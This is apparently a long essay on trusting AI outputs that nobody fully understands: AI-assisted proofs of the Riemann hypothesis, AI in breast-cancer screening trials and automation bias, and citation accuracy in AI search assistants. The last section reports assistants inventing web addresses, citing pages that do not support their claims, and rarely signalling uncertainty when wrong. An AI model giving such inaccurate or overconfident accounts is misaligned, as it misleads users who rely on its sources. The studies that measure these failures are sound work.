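Computers have contributed to famous proofs for fifty years. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, ranks such proofs by how much of each a human has followed.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. They also showed that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map needing a fifth colour, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would always lead to one for the whole. No such smallest map can exist, so four colours are always enough. People devised and understood this strategy, but a computer did the case-by-case checking,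 which was too long for anyone to follow.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko soon asked whether a proof that no mathematician has surveyed in full is still a proof. If an argument must be surveyed to count as a proof, then people who accept the theorem are relying instead on evidence that a computer worked properly.

Haken didn't think mathematicians lost anything by not reading the computer's part of the proof. At a congress in Helsinki in 1978, he distinguished the proof, a finite sequence of elementary logical steps, from the demonstration that a person reads. A computer could print the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, he said, "but who wanted to see it?" Mathematicians generally agreed that the computer's part was tedious and not deep.

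Tymoczko's requirement is also hard to state in a way that excludes only computers. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages, so it would probably fail too if a single person had to survey the whole proof. If several people may divide the work, defenders of the requirement have to explain why a well-tested program may not do part of it.

The next case, the Kepler conjecture, added a proof assistant. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales proved it with the help of large computations, and in 2014 the Flyspeck project finished checking his proof formally. Hales had devised the strategy, and one person could explain it to another.

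In 2020 Peter Scholze, a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal, asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs. He understood the argument but wanted certainty, and Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* explains that nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure he was right. After half a year, the check confirmed that he was.

Alpöge's case is the reverse, because certainty came first and no one understood the whole proof. Gamburd had predicted something like it. He expected machines to produce proofs that people could not read, rather than ones they simply had not read, because training rewards a proof that passes the checker whether or not anyone can follow it. His ranking depends on the point at which people stop understanding, which came long after machines were first involved.

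### Turning the code into an explanation

Much of the proof's length turned out to be avoidable, although at seventeen million lines it looked like the unreadable proof that Gamburd had in mind. ITHome describes a volunteer project which found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code removed at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

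Sernau, his colleagues and Claude did far better by rewriting the proof. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across files, and then repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. One version has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and no mathematician had read it all the way through when the team released it. A proof assistant makes this kind of rewrite much safer, because anyone can use it to confirm that the shorter proof still establishes the same theorems.

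Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has gone furthest towards an explanation. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he set out the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. In the simplest example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size, so proving that it is smaller proves that it is zero. Rubinstein worked with three AI systems, and his 265-page draft still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and by 1 December neither had received a full independent review.

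Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, calls this kind of work "proof digestion". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes a lecture in which Tao argued that mathematicians should put less weight on being first to prove something and more on exposition, refereeing and publication. He also wants them to find a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". One old precedent is the proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Paolo Ruffini nearly proved this in 1799, but his argument took 500 pages and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824.

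Mathematicians can sometimes digest AI proofs quickly too. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has since moved it to a category called "Active problems". That summary wrongly attributes the proof to the mathematician Michael Atiyah, so its details need confirming.

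### The dispute over releasing it

Mathematicians were already arguing about proofs that nobody had yet understood. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. One signatory, James Maynard of the University of Oxford, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes problem was never only about the answer; "it was about the human understanding behind it" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and explain its results, but gave the group no say in how fast the company pursues new ones.

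In November, critics began to fault Alpöge himself. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told *Nature* that the release was "garbled" and that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first.

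Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, though he tells his students that the goal is understanding and not a race to prove things "by button pressing". He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's view, Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari wrote that now "the work on RH can begin".

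As reported, Conrad and Granville object to how Alpöge behaved and do not claim that the theorem might be false. The evidence on his behavior is mixed. He conceded that the code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up, so other people spent time on a mess he could have reduced. But the release let outsiders start checking, shortening and explaining the proof within days, which they could not have done if he had waited until he understood everything.

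"We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," Tao said, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and he compared it to strip-mining a landscape. In March he had told an interviewer that people value such problems because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Rubinstein's outline suggests that this proof may contain such connections, since it links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. If so, mathematicians could eventually learn more from the proof than they did in the first weeks.

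### Is understanding a condition of knowledge?

Gamburd traces a strict answer back to Descartes and Locke, who held that we can know a theorem only by seeing why it holds. In this tradition, a reasonable person follows the proof of Pythagoras' theorem rather than taking Euclid's word for it.

Working mathematicians don't meet that standard. They use theorems whose proofs they have never read, because they trust the people who have. A defender of the strict view can reply that this trust rests on someone having understood why each theorem was true, and that no one yet understands this for the Riemann hypothesis.

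The reply has some force, but it conflates two things that this person provided: assurance that every step follows from the ones before it, and an explanation. Several independent kernels now give that assurance for a proof of this length better than a tired referee could, but no kernel provides an explanation. Losing the explanation is a reason to say that people don't understand the theorem, though it isn't obviously a reason to say that they don't know it.

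The critics' own words suggest that they, too, consider the hypothesis known to be true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said, while putting the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 per cent. Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Both remarks would make little sense from someone who thought its truth was still unknown.

Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is also enough for some important uses. Thousands of published results are proved on the assumption that it holds. Anyone who knows the hypothesis is true can drop that assumption without understanding how the proof works.

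A mathematician can also have understanding without knowledge. On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of the hypothesis that takes a different route and was developed without AI. He had worked on it for almost 12 years and presumably understands his own ideas well. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which Conrad, Masullo's former thesis adviser, calls the proof credible and free of major gaps, while Masullo says it is not ready to submit. Until someone completes and checks the draft, no one can know from it that the hypothesis is true.

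To know the theorem through the kernels' acceptance of its proof, people still need to understand what the formal statement means. If nobody did, they would learn only that some string of symbols follows from some axioms. They also need to know roughly how a kernel works and why several kernels are unlikely to share a mistake. Understanding the proof itself is valuable but not necessary for knowing the theorem in this way.

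Someone who understands a proof can say under what conditions it would fail and how far it extends. Alpöge could say only that he expected his method to extend to a still broader version of the hypothesis. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to some other functions, with a Lean proof that assumes three outside results as axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that those axioms match the theorems they are supposed to represent.

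### Two claims that outsiders could not check

Alpöge published a second result on 20 November, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Their 79-page paper claims a blowup with no outside force, the case that OpenAI's proof had left open. One key step depends on a numerical certificate, a data file that others need to confirm the calculation. They did not release the file with the paper, though they said they would release it. In late November Hindustan Times reported that it was still missing, so readers could study the argument but not yet verify it.

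They could do neither with OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of fundamental particles. Solving the Clay problem requires a proof that the theory has a sound mathematical foundation and a "mass gap", a minimum energy for anything other than empty space. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. It kept the 1,147-page proof private and left the decision about publishing it to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who said they first wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

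As of early November, the committee had not released it, according to Hindustan Times. Careful review before publication may spare mathematicians another unreadable paper, which is much of what Conrad and Granville wanted from Alpöge. But it also means everyone else must rely on five people's judgment. By contrast, dozens of people had recompiled Alpöge's code within two days of its release, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and did not have to take his word for it.

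## AI in breast screening, accepted on trial results

Radiologists who use AI to look for breast cancer have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because no program can prove from a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, that a woman is healthy. Screening programmes have begun to use AI anyway, because radiologists found more cancers with it in large studies. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, some clinics in the United States and Hungary already use it, as does the programme in Denmark's capital region.

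### What the radiologist sees

Screening is for women without symptoms. In Germany, each woman has four images taken, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague, and if the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for more tests. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, can then show whether she has cancer. Screening finds cancer in about six women in a thousand, so radiologists spend most of their time reading images of healthy breasts.

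Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe Vara MG, a commercial system for assessing mammograms. Its developers trained neural networks on more than two million mammograms, labelled with the help of radiologists' reports and biopsy results. For each new examination, the system scores each image and combines the scores into one number between 0 and 1. One version of the model, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, tags about 60 per cent of examinations as normal. Another, tuned to avoid false alarms, flags the most suspicious 1.5 per cent.

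A radiologist cannot follow how the system reaches such a score. The score comes from a huge number of multiplications by weights, which training adjusted until the outputs matched the labels. These weights don't correspond to features a doctor would name, such as a ragged edge. The system can mark a suspicious region, but it doesn't show what is wrong there. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caused a practical problem in a test of a Google system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), because the NHS software required a reason for every recall and the AI did not supply one.

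When the AI marks a region, the radiologist can check that region. But to check a "normal" tag directly, she would have to read the whole examination as if there were no AI, and the tag would then save her no work. The results that people have to accept on the system's track record are therefore mainly the "normal" ones.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious regions for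 the radiologists.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the AI group's examinations went to a single reader, which explains most of the saving in work. If 90 examinations in 100 need one reading and 10 need two, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45 per cent, close to the measured cut of 44 per cent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that detection still rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women.

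Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Detecting these cancers is called overdiagnosis, and treating them is called overtreatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose in the two years after a screening that found nothing. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000).

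The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and the result just meets that standard. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so they do not show that AI reduces them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) wrongly presented the 12 per cent difference as an established reduction.

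Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group. According to ecancer, screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group's total was 65 higher. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the control group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

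Chance aside, then, most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been found within two years. Many would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, but they raise measured sensitivity just as much. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

Because the researchers assigned women to the procedures at random, they can attribute the difference in detection to the procedure. But they tested radiologists working with AI, so the trial provides little evidence about how the AI would perform alone. They also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

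### The German study

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered more varied conditions, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 sites and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in Vara's software, so assignment was not random. Some of the study's authors work for Vara.

Radiologists' freedom to choose which software to use nearly invalidated the comparison. The "normal" tags were visible in the list of examinations waiting to be read. Some radiologists read the tagged ones in Vara's software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's could not at first enlarge all four images together. The AI group therefore included a disproportionate number of healthy women.

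The researchers learned of the habit while still collecting data and changed their analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given who read them and how the AI had tagged them. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After weighting, they were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates hardly differed between the groups.

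The weighting is reasonable, and a test with a dummy intervention, which should have had no effect, found almost none. But weighting corrects only for factors the researchers recorded. If a glance at the images also influenced which software radiologists chose, some bias could remain.

Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. Not all of these cases become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM therefore makes the worry about overdiagnosis more pressing. Counting interval cancers requires two to three years of follow-up.

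### How much a track record proves

As with the network that sorted identity photographs, a test with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose six women in 1,000 have cancer, and a test has 80 per cent sensitivity (the share of women with cancer it flags) and 97 per cent specificity (the share of healthy women it clears). It flags about 5 of the 6 women with cancer and about 30 of the 994 healthy women, so about one in seven of the women it flags has cancer. Of the roughly 965 women it clears, about one has cancer.

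Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both arms of MASAI. At that rate, there would be 15 false alarms instead of 30, and one in four flagged women would have cancer.

Suppose a hospital tries a system on n cases and it makes no mistakes. Its error rate p may still be above zero, since the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is 5 per cent, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the hospital can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, provided the cases are independent and typical of future cases.

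In screening, 300 correct readings in a row are weak evidence that a program can detect cancer. About six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4 per cent of the time and would have about a one-in-six chance of reading 300 ordinary examinations without a mistake. Only examinations of women with cancer can show whether a system misses cancers. To show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, researchers would need it to detect about 300 cancers in a row. They would have to screen about 50,000 women to include that many cancers, then wait for any missed ones to appear.

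A sensitivity figure means little unless the reader knows which cancers were counted, and that depends on the length of follow-up. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers that the original screening had found, the Google system's sensitivity was 91 per cent. When they added those that emerged over the next 39 months, it was 54 per cent. The AI still did better than the first human reader, whose sensitivity was 44 per cent when the later cancers were included.

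### Reliability as a reason to believe

Computational reliabilists hold that a good enough track record can justify believing a system whose workings nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek listed four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks that the program computes correctly and that its results fit the world, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

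Each has a counterpart in screening. Researchers compare the AI's scores with biopsies and later diagnoses, and repeat the comparison in different conditions. Eisemann and colleagues did this by age, breast density and screening round, and found higher detection in every subgroup. Trials provide a record of the AI's performance, including its failures. Labelling the training images required radiologists' expertise, as does deciding which tests are worth running.

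Durán's definition of reliability is too loose, because a program that calls every mammogram normal also gives true outputs most of the time. The definition should require reliability separately for women with cancer and women without it. Even then, someone must decide how many false alarms are worth one more detected cancer, which no measure of reliability can determine.

The philosopher Alex London defends relying on opaque AI by pointing out that medicine already accepts treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces inflammation, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. If trials are enough to justify using a drug, it seems arbitrary to require an explanation of how software works before using it.

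The comparison with aspirin holds for a fixed AI system in a fixed setting. An aspirin tablet is much the same in every hospital, but an AI system receives different images when a hospital buys a new scanner, and its makers also change it. Vara replaced its AI models three times during PRAIM.

Flaws in the available explanations make them less attractive as a check on AI outputs. Sánchez notes that methods which explain a network's output after the fact can contradict one another about the same prediction, and that their explanations can change when the image barely does. A persuasive explanation may therefore increase a doctor's trust without helping her tell right outputs from wrong ones. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test predictions against real outcomes, which requires no claim about how the system works internally.

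Relying on trial results seems the better policy for deciding whether to use a system on women like those in the trial. Some insight into the network could still help with cases outside the trial. If the network had learned to recognise one scanner's image processing instead of diseased tissue, a trial on that scanner might not reveal the problem.

### Which women the record covers

A screening system has one track record for all women, another for women with dense breasts, another for women at their first screening, and so on. Every woman belongs to many of these groups, so it is unclear which record should be used to judge how reliable the system is for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The record for all women may hide poor performance in the group that matters to a particular woman, but narrower groups have fewer cases to judge by.

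Kelly and colleagues faced the second difficulty. Their British data covered 115,973 women, but only 21 of the women recorded as having mixed ethnicity had cancer. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. By the calculation above, even a system that caught all 21 could still miss up to 13 per cent of cancers in such women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a fair test needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each subgroup, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The MASAI trial did not collect information on race or ethnicity, so its results could not be broken down by either.

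One reply is that radiologists have the same problem. Nobody knows how well a given radiologist reads the mammograms of each ethnic group, but patients rely on her anyway. Besides, a difference between women matters only if it affects how well the network reads their images, as breast density plausibly does and the day of the week they are screened does not.

The reply is good enough to justify using AI where it has done at least as well as radiologists, and Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities. But the reply also concedes that we need some knowledge of how the system could fail to decide that breast density matters and the day of the week doesn't. Success rates alone don't supply that knowledge, so computational reliabilism has to get it from its requirement for expert knowledge.

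### When the scanner changes

Kelly and colleagues also found that the Google system would have recalled 6.3 per cent of women imaged on an older Hologic scanner and 10.9 per cent of those imaged on a newer one. They then ran the system at 12 sites in London in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold with data from around 2016. At the two screening services involved, it flagged 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent.

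After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold. The AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent, still above the human readers' 4.7 per cent. Raising the threshold was a sensible repair because the AI could still rank suspicious images above healthy ones. The researchers expect that larger changes may require developers to retrain the model.

A reliabilist can say that people should trust a maintained process, which includes monitoring and adjustment. Hospitals don't always monitor and adjust the systems they use. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not detect these error rates.

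Monitoring works better for false alarms than for missed cancers. A jump in recalls is visible within weeks. If a new scanner made the AI overlook tumours, recalls might fall, which would look like an improvement. The mistake would become clear only over the following years, as interval cancers were diagnosed. A hospital that changes its scanners should therefore test the AI on images of known cancers taken with the new scanners before relying on its "normal" results.

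### What a patient is owed

A trial shows that a group of women does better on average, but a particular woman may want to know why the AI reached its result about her. If the AI flags her, later tests can give her an answer that doesn't depend on it. If it clears her, she normally has no further tests, and nobody can tell her what the result was based on.

A radiologist who clears a mammogram can often say little more than that she saw nothing suspicious, though unlike the AI she can look again and answer questions. When an AI system takes over part of the radiologist's work, the woman being screened could at least be told that it did and how often such results are wrong, and have someone responsible to complain to.

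The average benefit of AI can also conflict with the claims of individual women. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, with 15 per cent fewer recalls. But radiologists in the AI group found cancer in 20 women despite a "normal" tag, and those women would have received a false all-clear. Screening without AI fails other women, and more of them, so this is not a decisive objection to automation, but it is a reason to tell women that they would be giving up a radiologist's reading that might find a cancer the AI missed.

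Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, who wants doctors to be able to give a reason for following or rejecting an AI recommendation other than that the system made it. This is hard to reconcile with computational reliabilism. If a system has proved more accurate than the doctor on similar cases, its recommendation is itself a good reason to follow it. It is still reasonable to require the doctor to explain why she thinks this case is like the tested ones.

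In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (August 2026), Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt set three conditions that a system must meet in addition to being reliably accurate. It must communicate the limits of its competence (humility), let users inspect and contest the basis of an output (access), and treat users and affected communities as people with knowledge of their own (resistance to epistemic injustice). They wrote the framework mainly for systems that generate text, but they extend it to decision-support systems whose outputs people treat as evidence.

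Vara's system makes some allowance for uncertainty by leaving about 40 per cent of examinations without a "normal" tag, but it gives no warning when a tagged examination comes from an unfamiliar scanner. Access is also partial, since radiologists could reject its alerts, and did so more than half the time, but could not inspect the reasons behind them. Meeting the last condition requires a person to listen to the woman and be free to overrule the "normal" tag, because a network that receives only images cannot take account of a lump she has felt.

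The framework's access requirement seems too strict if it means being able to inspect the network's actual grounds. It would then rule out relying on any of these systems, even if trials find that using one detects more cancers. Screening programmes can meet the requirement if access means having the evidence of accuracy and the power to object, though that power helps only if radiologists use it when the AI is wrong.

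### Radiologists who follow wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which built up trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

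| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, but they exaggerate its likely effect in practice. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists did not read the mammograms without suggestions. Part of each gap may therefore reflect the help from correct suggestions rather than the harm from wrong ones.

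Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared how ten NHS readers interpreted 60 examinations unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent.

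So the readers were good at dismissing false marks but bad at noticing cancers the AI had not marked. That fits, since a mark shows the reader where to look, while the absence of marks gives her no reason to look anywhere in particular. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers suggest manufacturers set thresholds to miss fewer cancers without adding marks. Readers spent a median of 34 seconds on examinations with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

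Other experiments found smaller effects. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong.

The PRAIM results may show slight signs of the same bias in routine work. Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 when neither radiologist used Vara's software and 1.3 when at least one did. This is weak evidence, because the rates are based on only 25 and 20 cancers respectively and the two groups of women may have differed. Vara's software guards against the bias by showing its alerts for suspicious examinations only after the radiologist has made her own judgment,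 but it shows the "normal" tags beforehand.

MASAI's results already include any harm from automation bias, because the radiologists in the trial were exposed to the AI's mistakes, and they still detected more cancers. But those results hold only while the AI makes mistakes at about the same rate as in the trial. Suppose the AI misses 20 cancers in 100 and readers catch 39 per cent of those, as in the NHS experiment, so that about 12 go undetected. If a new scanner doubled the AI's misses to 40, about 24 would go undetected. Readers who caught 71 per cent of those 40, as they did unaided in the experiment, would miss only about 12.

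## AI answers that cite their sources

Search-connected assistants, such as ChatGPT with web search and the AI Overviews above Google's results, provide links along with their answers. Users can open these links to check an answer directly, at least in part, whereas a radiologist who sees a "normal" tag has nothing to look up.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, separates the questions of whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose, given its date, its methods and the people it studied. A working link shows only that the source exists.

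### How an assistant attaches its sources

The assistant begins by searching. In the most common form of retrieval-augmented generation, software splits source texts into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how the software then retrieves passages on which to base an answer. Even at this stage, the search may miss the best page, or the splitting may separate a finding from the sentence that limits it to, say, children under five.

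A language model then writes the answer, with the retrieved passages as part of its input. The model can also draw on patterns it learned in training, so some sentences may not come from those passages. Rewording a passage can also change its meaning. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reproduces an answer which claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The answer cited a NASA page, but NASA had announced only that astronomers had used Webb for the first time to confirm that such a planet exists.

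Some assistants add citations as they write. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which sources search assistants cite, includes typical instructions, which tell the model to mark each factual claim with a source's ID and to use only IDs that the search returned. Software can then turn the IDs into links, which makes it hard for the model to invent a web address. But the model produces the IDs the same way it produces any other text, so it can cite a real page for a claim the page doesn't make.

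Other systems add citations afterwards. Liu and colleagues mention a method that retrieves evidence for a finished text and edits the text to fit that evidence. Such a system may accept a page that only nearly agrees with the sentence it is meant to support. The link also doesn't show where the claim originally came from.

Research agents, which compile long reports from many searches, pass information through more steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a design in which a planner program makes a plan, researcher programs each write a one-page note, and a writer program composes the report. The writer program may take a claim from the plan, which is not a source, or guess it from a page's title. Each note also has its own reference numbers, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another.

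### Measuring whether citations support an answer

Liu and colleagues defined two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. For simplicity, each sentence counts as one statement. Every sentence about the outside world needs a citation, however obvious it seems.

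Suppose a visitor asks about a maritime museum and an assistant returns four sentences.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What is on those pages |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931. | A | A gives the year as 1931 |
| It has 400 ship models and a working lighthouse lamp. | B, C | B mentions only the models, C only the lamp |
| Admission is free. | B, D | B mentions free entry on Sundays; D is about another museum |
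| It closes on Mondays. | None | |

The citations fully support only the first two of the four sentences, so recall is 50 per cent. Three of the five citations count towards precision, which is therefore 60 per cent. Page A counts, and so do B and C after the second sentence, because together they support all of it. The two citations for free admission don't count, because B supports the claim only for Sundays and D doesn't support it at all.

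Either measure can mislead by itself. If the assistant dropped the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100 per cent, but the visitor would still expect free admission on a Tuesday. An assistant that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

Liu and colleagues had 34 trained annotators judge how four assistants answered 1,450 questions. Average recall was 51.5 per cent and average precision 74.5 per cent. The assistants with the lowest precision were rated the most useful. Four assistants are too few to establish a general pattern, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An assistant that copies its sources closely will cite them accurately, even if the copied text doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences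 about biological evolution.

### From broken links to unsupported claims

Companies have since replaced the assistants tested in that study and those tested in 2025. The older scores are still a useful record of which errors were common.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. It took ten excerpts from each of 20 publishers, choosing only those for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. It then asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37 per cent for Perplexity and 94 per cent for Grok 3. In 154 of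 Grok 3's 200 answers, the citation led to an error page.

ChatGPT identified the wrong article in 134 of its 200 answers but indicated uncertainty in only 15. The test was unusual, since few people start with an exact quotation and ask where it came from. The researchers also ran each query only once, and some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites. Blocking could explain why a tool failed to find an article, but it doesn't justify giving a made-up web address.

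The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC used more ordinary questions in May and June 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then rated 2,709 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31 per cent, for example because a claim was missing from the cited page or the answer gave no source at all. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, against 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

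Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as news. It linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in its answer. The broadcasters had told the assistants to use their material where possible. They are not neutral raters, because they have a commercial and public interest in how AI companies treat that material. They did report that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since the BBC's earlier study.

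SourceCheckup, an audit of medical answers, checked individual statements against the sources cited for them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that a valid link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the claim, even when the model had retrieved its sources through a search.

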